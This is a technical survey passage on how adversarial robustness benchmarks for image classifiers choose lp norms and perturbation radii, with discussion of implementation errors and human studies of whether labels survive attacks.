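On ImageNet, an l-infinity ball of radius 4/255 has about the same volume as an l2 ball of radius 2.95. This is almost exactly the customary l2 radius of 3.0, though that may be a coincidence. On CIFAR-10, the l2 radius that matches 8/255 in volume is 0.84, well above the customary 0.5. Tran and colleagues attribute the dominance of l-infinity partly to the weakness of l2 attacks, but at the customary CIFAR-10 radii the l2 attacker also has a smaller ball.

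Fawzi and colleagues agreed that l-infinity is probably better than l2 for MNIST, but built an example where l2 is better. Their toy pictures of a basketball and a soccer ball differ over a large area, but by at most 0.11 in any value. An l-infinity ball of that radius contains both pictures, while an l2 ball of equal volume does not. This makes l2 the safer choice for low-contrast classes that differ over large areas. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) suggests l0 for inputs whose features are either on or off, where a small change to a feature has no meaning. For an attacker who completely controls a few pixels, l0 or l1 is also a better fit than l-infinity.

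### Robust in one norm, fragile in another

Suppose two classifiers label an image "light" when a number computed from it is above 0.5 and "dark" when it is below. The first uses the average of the image's 3,072 values, and the second uses a single value. On a uniformly grey image in which every value is 0.6, each classifier's label changes once its number falls by 0.1. For the first classifier, the smallest perturbation that does this has size 0.1 in l-infinity, 5.5 in l2 and 307 in l1. For the second, it has size 0.1 in all three norms. Both classifiers are therefore robust on this image at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, but the second fails at an l2 radius of 0.5 and at an l1 radius of 12.

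For any linear score $w^\top x + b$ whose sign decides between two classes, the minimum distance is

$$\frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

so l-infinity robustness depends on the sum of the absolute weights ($q = 1$) and l1 robustness on the largest one ($q = \infty$). Goodfellow and colleagues showed that l-infinity adversarial training of a linear classifier resembles a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Such penalties favour a few large weights over many small ones, which is the wrong shape for resisting l1 attacks.

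Deep networks show a similar pattern. Tran and colleagues ran AutoAttack for 20 steps against four networks on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with radii of 12 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 0.03 in l-infinity. Three of the networks were trained against l-infinity attacks. Maini and colleagues trained the fourth against all three norms at once.

| Network | Clean | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
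| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 92.9% | 10.7% | 68.8% | 67.3% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 89.5% | 8.6% | 64.1% | 67.6% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 90.7% | 7.1% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| Maini and colleagues, 2020 | 83.5% | 49.0% | 65.9% | 44.1% |

The l-infinity networks hold up under l2 perturbations of size 0.5 because real networks don't depend on a single input value, and because 0.5 is less than a third of the l2 size of the perturbations in their training. Neither fact guarantees l2 robustness at that size. A network that is correct throughout the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 is guaranteed to be correct in l2 only up to 0.031, and a network that is correct throughout the l2 ball of radius 0.5 is guaranteed to be correct in l-infinity only up to 2.3/255.

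Training against all three norms gave the fourth network at least 38 points more robust accuracy in l1 and about 23 points less in l-infinity. Tran and colleagues wrote an attack that picks, for each input value, the norm whose step does the most damage, and it reduced this network's accuracy to 26.0%. But the attack gives each norm's group of values the full radius, so the combined perturbation can lie outside all three balls, and 26.0% is not a robust accuracy in any of them. Goodfellow had hoped that some simple method would do well both inside the ball and beyond it, but by 2018 the best defences trained directly on the benchmark's measure and did not generalise outside the ball.

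### Sparse, smooth and concentrated perturbations

The standard norms are three points on a continuous scale. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested values of $p$ from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, on nine network architectures and four datasets, including flowers and German traffic signs. For each network, dataset and norm, they chose the radius that cut accuracy to a third of its clean value, so that every attack was equally effective. They then scored the perturbations on two measures of sparsity, meaning that a few values carry most of the change, and three of smoothness, meaning that neighbouring pixels change alike. One of the sparsity measures, for a perturbation of $N$ values, is

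$$\frac{\sqrt{N} - \|\delta\|_1 / \|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

which is 0 when all changes have the same size and 1 when only one value changes.

Duhme and colleagues found that sparsity peaked near $p = 1.3$, not at 1, and smoothness levelled off around 1.4. The best compromise was about 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers, which varied more. The peak away from $p = 1$ is less surprising given that they had to use a different attack algorithm at exactly $p = 1$, and it gave less sparse results than the main algorithm did at $p = 1.01$. They also did not have people look at the images. The study is evidence that l1 and l2 are not special, but it does not show whether a benchmark at $p = 1.4$ would be better, and it did not cover l-infinity.

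An l1 radius doesn't force an attacker to concentrate the changes in a few values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the l1 radius fixed while tightening a cap on the change to any single value, from no limit down to 2/255. They ran three l1 attacks on six pairings of a standardly trained network and a dataset, with an l1 radius of 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success.

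In all 18 cases, a cap of 32/255 or less on the change to any value was enough to retain at least 95% of the attack's success. At the chosen caps, the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. The median share of success retained was 97%, which is not very informative because the selection rule already required 95%. The strongest illustration is an ImageNet network on which one attack succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. Those capped perturbations lie inside RobustBench's l-infinity ball for ImageNet. At an l1 radius of 20, they can change at most 1,275 of the 150,528 values by the full 4/255.

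The cap has to apply while the attack is searching. When Shirian and colleagues clipped perturbations to 16/255 only after the search, one attack succeeded 3.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.9% when it searched under the cap. Results varied more for adversarially trained networks. For the two l-infinity-trained transformers, one of the attacks met the 95% requirement only without a cap. That fits the collapse of l-infinity-trained networks under l1 attacks, which make strong, isolated changes that the networks' training never included.

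### How well lp distance tracks what people see

Researchers often justify a small radius by saying that the altered image looks the same to a person. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a small lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look the same to a person.

Two images can look almost the same even when the distance between them is large. After small rotations and shifts, two CIFAR-sized photographs, of a dog and a horse, looked almost unchanged, but each differed from its original in at least 3,010 of 3,072 values and by an l2 distance of at least 15.83, more than thirty times the RobustBench radius. The transformed images also fooled a network.

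For the other half of the argument, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people to choose one of ten labels for each picture. One group saw the originals, another saw images that an attack had altered to fool a network, and a third saw images at a similar distance from the originals that were meant to mislead people as well. For MNIST, a team member made the third group's images by hand in a photo editor.

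| Images and distance | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The CIFAR-10 distances are twelve and three times the radii in use now, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that smaller thresholds might be sufficient, so their study is not evidence against 8/255. It does show that two images at the same distance can look very different (79% against 36% in the l-infinity case).

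Later measurements at smaller radii also suggest that attacks with the same radius can differ in how visible they are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on vision-language models, all at an l-infinity radius of 16/255. Ten people each looked at 40 altered images, ten per attack, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of the two least visible ones. The group is small, but a gap that large is hard to explain by chance.

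Much of the gap between the measured size of a change and how noticeable it is comes from where the change falls. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that people notice changes more easily on flat areas than on textured ones, and are more sensitive to shifts in red and green than in blue. An l-infinity ball allows the same maximum change per pixel in a patch of clear sky as in a patch of gravel.

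Researchers also use automatic measures of similarity. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares a trained network's internal responses to the two images, and equals 0 for identical ones. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), attacks at 8/255 had a mean LPIPS of 0.067. Cropping two pixels from the edge and resizing gave 0.074, and a near-lossless JPEG copy gave 0.006. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, lists a mean LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so distortion varies widely at a fixed radius.

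### Other distances, and the reply

Each of these faults has prompted an alternative. Spatial attacks rotate, shift or bend the image without limiting the change in pixel values. Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness an attacker has to move and how far, so shifting a line by one pixel counts as a small change. *DASH* (2025) describes attacks that add up colour differences on a scale designed for human vision, and others that confine the change to fine detail, where people are less likely to notice it. Attacks can also limit a learned distance such as LPIPS. Shirian and colleagues list, among other alternatives, work by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues that tests defences on kinds of distortion they were not designed to handle.

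None of these distances has replaced the lp norms, partly because they have faults of their own. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its slightly transformed copy. SSIM also rated an image in which two actors' faces had been swapped as more similar to the original (0.95) than a copy with mild noise (0.87). Combining measures doesn't automatically help, because requiring an image to satisfy all of them still excludes any harmless rotation that one measure excludes, and requiring it to satisfy only one still admits any bad image that one measure admits.

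In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out another weakness of learned distances. If a network can put two identical-looking images in different classes, then distance inside a network is not a reliable measure of how similar images look to people.

Some critics doubt that perceptual similarity is the right target. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by what they have to preserve. Only some need a change that nobody can detect. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match needs viewers to be able to follow the fight, and viewers will tolerate cropping or a wide border. Other attackers only need an input that doesn't look suspicious, and may not start from an existing image. On this view, a better perceptual distance would still fail to model these attackers.

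Goodfellow largely agreed that the norm ball is a research tool and not a model of real attacks, so he did not want to match human perception more closely for its own sake. He thought an improved test should either label more images reliably or resemble a real threat more closely.

The usual defence of lp benchmarks is that lp robustness is necessary, though not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues argue that the lp threat model is very limited, but that a classifier that fails inside an lp ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. This holds whenever the realistic attacker can also make every change in the ball, as someone who uploads an edited file can, because allowing more images cannot raise robust accuracy. The argument is weaker for an attacker who has to put a sticker on a road sign, since a camera won't reproduce chosen changes of 8/255 in every value.

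The claim also doesn't apply to image damage that no attacker caused, as the standard network's better accuracy in heavy fog showed. Failure at 8/255 is strong evidence against a classifier that faces attackers with direct access to its input. For other uses, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) gives the more practical advice to test several kinds of perturbation, because no single type that is simple to define is likely to be enough.

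## Setting the radius

The papers that introduced the customary radii contain little or no argument for the exact values. A research group chose a number for its experiments, and other groups reused it so that scores could be compared. Many results depend on that choice. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) counts 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them report results at only one radius.

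### Where the numbers came from

Goodfellow and colleagues justified a radius of 0.25 for MNIST by arguing that, because its pixels are nearly black and white, a classifier should cope with any value in a band 0.5 wide. Three years later, Mądry and colleagues trained and tested at 0.3, which widens the band to 0.6, without explaining the change. Carlini, in *yet another broken defense*, calls 0.3 the most common bound for MNIST defences and illustrates it on a picture of a 7 with every pixel brightened, every pixel darkened, or some of each. A black pixel can rise to 0.3 and a white one can fall to 0.7. These changes are easy to see, but the digit stays legible because the ink is still brighter than the background. On a purely black-and-white image, rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 would undo any perturbation smaller than 0.5.

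For CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues used a radius of 0.1, but on preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it does not convert directly to pixel values. Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, now written as 8/255. Their main text has no experiment linking that radius to what people see.

Tsipras and Mądry, who had both worked on that paper, used a different radius in a study published a year later. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and an l2 radius of 0.314 (80/255) for the same images. Its authors remark that the right set of perturbations depends on the domain.

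ImageNet radii varied even more. The panda image that GoogLeNet misclassified as a gibbon was perturbed with a radius of 0.007 on that network's input scale, which is about one step of an 8-bit image, or 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio later attacked ImageNet networks at up to 16/255. Tsipras and colleagues used 0.005, or 1.3/255, on Restricted ImageNet, which merges similar classes into a few broad ones such as dog and bird.

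| Work | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | l-infinity 0.25 | l-infinity 0.1, after preprocessing | l-infinity, about 1/255 |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | l-infinity 0.3 | l-infinity 8/255 | none |
| Tsipras and colleagues, 2018 | l-infinity 0.3, l2 1.5 | l-infinity 4/255, l2 0.314 | l-infinity 1.3/255, l2 1 (Restricted ImageNet) |
| Croce and colleagues, from 2020 | none | l-infinity 8/255, l2 0.5 | l-infinity 4/255 |

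The l2 radius of 0.5 has the least documented history of the current standards. The 2021 paper on RobustBench lists 17 networks at that radius, the oldest from 2019, but contains no derivation of the value.

Earlier papers used both 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 within about a year of each other, and values from 1/255 to 16/255 for ImageNet. The radii were therefore less settled than Croce and colleagues suggest when they describe them as "established in the literature". Their leaderboard probably did more to establish the radii than the earlier papers had.

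### Precision and the distance between classes

The argument from image precision is the oldest and the strictest, since the 8-bit format that Goodfellow and colleagues relied on supports a radius of 1/255 at most. (Rounding to the nearest step only erases changes smaller than half of that.)

The same reasoning can extend to larger radii if people can do the task with coarser images. Storing a picture with 16 shades per colour channel instead of 256 changes each value by at most 8/255, and storing it with 32 shades changes each by at most 4/255. If people can still name the pictures at 16 shades, that gives some support for a radius of 8/255, but the ball also contains every other image with changes up to that size. These include patterns that an attacker has coordinated across the whole picture, whereas rounding errors are not coordinated this way.

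A second approach bases the radius on the distance between classes. Fawzi and colleagues measure a classifier's robustness as the average l2 size of the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction, and prove limits on this robustness that depend on how distinguishable the classes are. A related rule of thumb sets the radius about one order of magnitude below the mean distance from an image to the opposite class.

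Their toy problem shows why such a rule is attractive. One class of images contains a single vertical line, the other a single horizontal line, and the vertical class is also slightly brighter overall. If the images are 5 by 5 pixels, with 0.02 added to every pixel in the vertical class and subtracted from every pixel in the horizontal class, a classifier that only sums the pixels gets every image right. An l2 change of 0.1 is enough to fool it, while turning a vertical line into a horizontal one takes a change of 2.84. A radius of a tenth of that distance, 0.28, leaves the line obvious and still exposes the classifier that relies on brightness.

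In real datasets, a mean distance hides the unusually close pairs, which determine whether the radius is safe. The rule also works poorly for l-infinity, where no two valid images are more than 1 apart, so a tenth of the distance is at most 0.1, a third of the radius used on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it could be as much as 25.5/255, about three times the standard radius, and the evidence that follows suggests this is large enough to damage the image.

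### What people can see

Most researchers justify a radius by looking at altered images. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 look like the originals. At 16/255, some look unchanged and others partly modified. At 32/255, the changes are clearly visible and often alter the class a person would assign. The researchers conclude that robustness at 32/255 has no practical relevance. At 16/255, they want the classifier to keep its answer on images that still show the original class and change it to match human judgement on the rest.

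To make the changes visible in their illustrations, Tsipras and colleagues used much larger radii than in training, including 0.125 (about 32/255) on CIFAR-10. They too warned that perturbations this large could change an image's true class. Their list of large radii also includes 0.3 for MNIST in l-infinity, the same value they trained with. They almost certainly did not mean the warning to apply to that value, but its inclusion shows how loosely the literature has used the word "large".

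Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objected that DEEPSEC attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers at radii of 0.1 and 0.2, between three and six times the usual radius, and went as high as 0.6. The bound is meant to guarantee that a perturbation cannot change the true label. At 0.2 (51/255), a classifier may be right to change its answer, but the benchmark still counts the change as a failure.

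Invisibility is an awkward criterion even at small radii. It is stricter than necessary, since perturbations of 0.3 on MNIST are easy to see but leave the digits recognizable, and visibility depends on the viewer, the screen and the picture. A few examples that look fine are weak evidence about the worst image in the ball. Measuring class separation and testing people directly are stronger checks, and both are possible for a given dataset.

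### Radii taken from other norms, models and papers

A trusted radius in one norm can guide the choice of radius in another. By the equal-volume rule of Fawzi and colleagues, the l2 counterpart of an l∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is 0.84. Croce and Hein require only that neither ball contain the other, so that robustness in one norm does not automatically imply robustness in the other. For the same l∞ radius, this permits any l2 radius between 0.031 and 1.74 and any l1 radius between 0.031 and 96.4. These ranges include the customary values of 0.5 and 12, but also 0.1 and 50. With both methods, any problem with the starting radius carries over to the new one.

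Duhme and colleagues complain that researchers often choose the radius arbitrarily and then defend it by inspecting altered images. They instead use the radius at which accuracy under attack falls to a third of clean accuracy. This rule is sensible for comparing the shapes of perturbations across norms, but it can't be used to benchmark classifiers, because each one would score exactly a third of its clean accuracy. The standard CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy, so its radius would be the tiny one that reduces its accuracy to 31.6%. The current leader still has 73.71% accuracy at 8/255, so its radius would be well above that, perhaps large enough to start changing what the images show. An evaluator could use a single reference network to set one radius for every classifier, but the choice of that network would be arbitrary. The radius also depends on the attack, because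 a weaker attack needs a larger radius to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

Most people set the radius by precedent, which lets them compare a score at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with hundreds of others. A new dataset has no earlier scores to compare with, but researchers often carry the number over anyway. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) describes 4/255 as commonly used for image data, citing RobustBench, and applies it to medical images of 32 by 32 pixels, including CT slices and tissue samples. RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Neither precedent is evidence about whether a change of that size could hide a faint sign of disease.

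MNIST-style datasets have no settled radius either. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared neural networks with kernel machines, which classify an image by its similarity to stored training images. They adversarially trained models at 8/255 on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing. On KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters, they highlight results at 40/255, where one kernel machine keeps 73.4% accuracy and an adversarially trained network keeps 28.0%. The radius used for MNIST, 0.3, equals 76.5/255. The gap on KMNIST matters only if the characters stay readable after changes of 40/255, which has to be checked on KMNIST itself.

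Too large a radius can force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy even if no label changes. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for an artificial two-class problem. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are noisy but shifted towards the label by a small average amount η. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% clean accuracy. But an attacker with an l-infinity radius of 2η can shift the average of every weak feature towards the wrong label, and then no classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy can have more than 19% robust accuracy. If the radius is below η, the weak features still favor the correct label on average, so a robust classifier can use them.

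Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training at 4/255 lowered balanced accuracy (the average over classes) from 88.55% to 76.08% on tissue images and from 82.90% to 72.60% on retinal scans. It also raised accuracy on corrupted versions of the same images, from 24.89% to 45.78% for tissue and from 27.72% to 60.90% for retinal scans. Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on what the clinic needs, which a radius borrowed from work on photographs doesn't take into account.

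### The grey-image ceiling

In l-infinity there is a radius beyond which the test is meaningless for any classifier. Every value in an image lies between 0 and 1, so none is more than 0.5 away from 0.5:

$$|x_j - 0.5| \le 0.5 \quad \text{for every } j$$

At a radius of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniformly grey picture. A classifier gives that picture one label, which is wrong for every image of any other class. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

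Mądry and colleagues used this fact to challenge an earlier defence that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7. Its evaluation relied on a one-step attack, which evidently missed a grey image that fools every classifier. The highest radius in DEEPSEC, 0.6, is also above the ceiling. Carlini and colleagues include the general version in their evaluation checklist. Accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing at high distortion, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack.

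The ceiling is loose, because many images can be made uniform at a much smaller radius. A photograph in which every value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 can be turned plain grey at a radius of 0.1, the smaller of DEEPSEC's two CIFAR-10 settings. More generally, the l-infinity balls around two images overlap once the radius reaches half the distance between them. If the images belong to different classes, no classifier can be correct throughout both balls.

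Checking whether a perturbation can turn an image uniformly grey does not usefully limit the radius in the other norms. For a pure black-and-white image of CIFAR-10 size, this takes an l2 perturbation of $0.5\sqrt{3072}$, or 27.7, about 55 times the customary radius. An l2 radius can be far too large and still be well below that.

### Errors of unit, scale and rounding

After a radius is chosen, the code must apply it to the right values. Mundane mistakes at this step can change results by more than the differences between competing defences.

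Writing 8/255 as 0.031 (7.9/255), as in the three CIFAR-100 entries that RobustBench flags, has a small effect, but it can exceed the gaps in the ranking. The highest of the three has 62.55% clean accuracy and 30.20% robust accuracy, so it loses about four points per 1/255 if accuracy falls evenly with the radius. At that rate, the missing 0.1/255 adds about 0.4 points, more than the entry's 0.17-point lead over the next one, which has 30.03%. Tran and colleagues rounded further to 0.03, which is 7.65/255.

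Many networks take normalised inputs, meaning that the training code has subtracted a mean from each image and divided by a standard deviation. On CIFAR-10 that standard deviation is about 0.25 per channel. If the attack adds 8/255 to the normalised values, the picture itself changes by only about 2/255, and the classifier looks far more robust than it is. The evaluator should divide the radius by each channel's standard deviation, or make normalisation the first layer of the network and attack the unnormalised image. Networks that take values from −1 to 1 have a milder version of the problem, since 8/255 on that scale is 4/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. If a network takes values from 0 to 255, a radius of 0.031 (8/255) barely changes the image, and the result will match clean accuracy.

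Attack code keeps altered pixel values between 0 and 1, the valid range. Without this limit, an attacker on MNIST could lower a black background pixel to −0.3, a value no image file can hold, and the classifier would look less robust than it is.

Clipping the values back into range at the end can cause the opposite error. In l-infinity this does little harm, because the limits apply to each value separately, but in l1 it can leave most of the radius unused. The steepest l1 step at the customary CIFAR-10 radius of 12 puts the whole change on one value, which can move by at most 1, so clipping leaves no more than a twelfth of the allowed perturbation. Duhme and colleagues note that the standard form of one of AutoAttack's components clips in this way, and that its developers later wrote an l1 version that stays within the valid range during the search.

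ImageNet networks resize and crop photographs to different sizes, so the number of values an attacker can change varies. Croce and colleagues treat input size as a design choice, like architecture, and use a radius of 4/255 for every network because the l-infinity limit applies to each value separately. They accept that the search spaces are then not fully comparable. A network that takes 384 by 384 pixels gives the attacker 442,368 values to change, nearly three times as many as one that takes 224 by 224.

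Using the same radius for networks with different input sizes would be harder to defend in l2 than in l∞. An l2 perturbation of size 3.0, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by 2.0/255 at 224 pixels but only 1.15/255 at 384, so the network with the larger input would face a weaker attack. Matching the change per value would take a radius of about 5.1 at 384 pixels. Preprocessing can also shift the score at a fixed input size. Croce and colleagues found that a network's clean accuracy varied by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images out of 5,000, between versions of the same software library, probably because of small differences in resizing.

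Attacks work with decimal numbers, but an 8-bit file stores pixel values in whole steps of 1/255. If the l-infinity radius is exactly 8/255, rounding an altered image to the nearest step keeps it inside the ball. If the radius is 0.031, or about 7.9 steps, rounding can push a change up to 8 steps, which is outside the ball. To stay inside, an evaluator has to round towards the original image, which limits the change to 7 steps.

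Rounding matters more in the other norms. A perturbation that spreads an l2 radius of 0.5 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 2.3 steps. If every change rounds to 2, the l2 size falls to 0.43, and if every change rounds to 3, it rises to 0.65 and exceeds the radius. On ImageNet, an l1 radius of 40 spread evenly is 0.07 steps per value, so saving the image erases the perturbation. Real attacks concentrate their changes more than this, so some of the perturbation survives. An evaluator who claims that an attack works on actual image files should round the altered image, recheck its distance from the original, and run the classifier on the rounded version.

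## Checking that the radius preserves the true label

Even a correctly implemented radius can be too large, because robust accuracy assumes that every image within the radius keeps the original's class. Tests with people show that this assumption is unsafe on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, even though the distances between classes suggest otherwise.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues checked whether any two images of different classes lie closer together than twice the radius, which would make their balls overlap. For every training and test image in four datasets, they found the closest training image of another class in l-infinity distance. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, repeated the measurement and added CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 row below comes from their paper.

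| Dataset | Twice the customary radius | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.6 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.114 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.031 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In every dataset, training images with different labels are far enough apart that the perturbation balls around them do not overlap, though CIFAR-100 passes only narrowly. Its closest such pair is 17/255 apart, and two balls of radius 8/255 would touch at 16/255. MNIST would fail at a radius of 0.4, which some defences are claimed to withstand, because its closest pair is less than 0.8 apart.

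The SVHN figure depends on removing three of the 73,257 examples: both copies of an image that appears twice with different labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet also has a few bad examples like these.

Yang and colleagues then proved that enough distance between classes makes perfect robust accuracy possible. Let $\mathcal{X}_c$ be the set of all images of class $c$, and let $D(x, \mathcal{X}_c)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest of them. The classes are r-separated if any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Consider the classifier that picks the nearest class:

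$$G(x) = \arg\min_c D(x, \mathcal{X}_c)$$

Take an image $x$ of class $y$ and any $x'$ within distance $r$ of it. Since $x$ itself belongs to $\mathcal{X}_y$, the distance from $x'$ to class $y$ is at most $r$. Any image $z$ of another class is at least $2r$ from $x$, so by the triangle inequality

$$\|z - x'\| \ \ge\ \|z - x\| - \|x' - x\| \ \ge\ 2r - r \ =\ r$$

No other class is nearer to $x'$ than $y$, so $G$ outputs $y$ throughout the ball. A tie can occur only when the separation is exactly $2r$ and $x'$ lies on the edge of the ball. Yang and colleagues state the proof in terms of local Lipschitzness, a limit on how fast a classifier's scores can change with the image. For CIFAR-10, the measured separation gives $r = 0.106$, more than three times the customary radius. The group concluded that the loss of clean accuracy in robust training comes from the training methods, not the data.

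The theorem needs the complete set of images of each class, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. With only the training images, $G$ becomes a nearest-neighbour rule, which Park and colleagues found performs badly. Their table lists 81.77% for CIFAR-10 and 95.47% for CIFAR-100 as "accuracy", but they treat the figures as error rates in the text, and accuracy that high would be implausible for such a crude method. Images of the same class can be as far apart as any two images, so the nearest training image often belongs to the wrong class.

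For a benchmark user, the more serious gap is that the theorem assumes the labels inside the ball are correct. It shows that the benchmark never assigns two labels to the same image, but it cannot show that the assigned label matches what the image depicts.

### What people see at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether altered images keep their true labels. Their best CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of their research team and GPT-4 then labeled the altered versions of the other 2,629 images and rated their confidence in each label. The three people also labeled the originals.

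An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original class, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, which Bartoldson and colleagues call deceptive, the network and most raters gave the same wrong answer. One began as a horse and ended up looking like a dog. The remaining invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

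Removing the invalid images from the test raises the network's score:

$$\frac{7371}{10000} = 73.71\% \qquad\qquad \frac{7371}{10000 - 727} = \frac{7371}{9273} = 79.49\%$$

The people averaged about 1,675 correct answers on the 2,629 altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would have named the other 7,371 correctly, so they estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000, or 90.46%.

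Some of the missing 9.5 points are not due to the attack. The people did 25% worse on the altered images than on the originals, so their accuracy on the originals must have been between 85% and 89%, depending on whether the 25% is a relative drop or a difference in percentage points. They therefore misnamed roughly 300 to 400 of the originals, which accounts for three to four of the 9.5 points. These are hard pictures, since the network failed on all of them.

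The raters were a small panel of three colleagues from one laboratory, and they knew that the images had been altered. AutoAttack also searched only for images that fool a single network. A search aimed at people might find invalid images within the radius of other test images, including the 7,371 that no rater looked at. The count of 727 could therefore be too low or too high.

The 79.49% is not comparable with other models' 73% or 71%, because the correction drops only images on which this network failed and so could only raise its result. Another network would fail on a partly different set of images, so a fair comparison needs the same exclusion list for every model.

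Bartoldson and colleagues give a separate argument for a ceiling near 90%. They fitted formulas to the results of many training runs to predict how the loss under attack falls as networks and training sets grow. With unlimited data of perfect quality, the loss levels off at 0.48 in one formula and 0.52 in another, which they convert to accuracies of about 90% and 87%. The human test is better evidence, because agreement with the human figure depends on which formula is used, and both formulas extrapolate far beyond the runs they were fitted to.

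Invalid images can also enter training. A ten-step PGD attack, the kind that adversarial training uses, changed the same horse into something between a horse and a dog. A network that trains on such images learns to label them as horses.

### Why both findings hold

The measured distances are between photographs in a dataset, but an attack creates new images. A single ball of radius 8/255 contains vastly more possible images than the 60,000 in CIFAR-10.

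The altered horse picture that looks like a dog lies within 0.031 of the original, which is at least 0.220 from every dog in the training set. By the triangle inequality, the altered picture is at least 0.189 from all of those dogs, six times the radius. People see a dog anyway, because a picture doesn't have to be near any particular dog photograph to look like a dog.

The separation in l-infinity distance is less reassuring than it looks, because two photographs nearly always differ strongly at some pixel, if only in a corner of the background. The distance would be large even if the animals in the middle looked almost the same.

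### Other evidence at small radii

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect. Fort attacked a classifier that combines predictions at several image resolutions, using perturbations no larger than 8/255, and showed two of the resulting images to a lecture audience, who chose from a short list of classes. Most people took the altered house for a road and the altered sea for a mountain, as the classifier had. Two selected images are only anecdotal evidence, and Fort had co-designed the classifier. But the people and the classifier made the same mistakes, which would be odd if the perturbations were mere noise.

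Some of the problem lies in the original images. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (late 2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined the adversarial examples that a leading verification tool had found. They asked whether the network's new answer was defensible, for instance because the image could pass for either a 0 or a 6. A manual check found defensible answers in 79 of 695 examples (11.4%) for an MNIST network at a radius of 0.03, a tenth of the usual one, and in 35 of 615 (5.7%) for a CIFAR-10 network at 0.03. The paper reports 12.86% for MNIST, which doesn't match its counts. At so small a radius, the MNIST digits with defensible answers were most likely ambiguous before anyone altered them.

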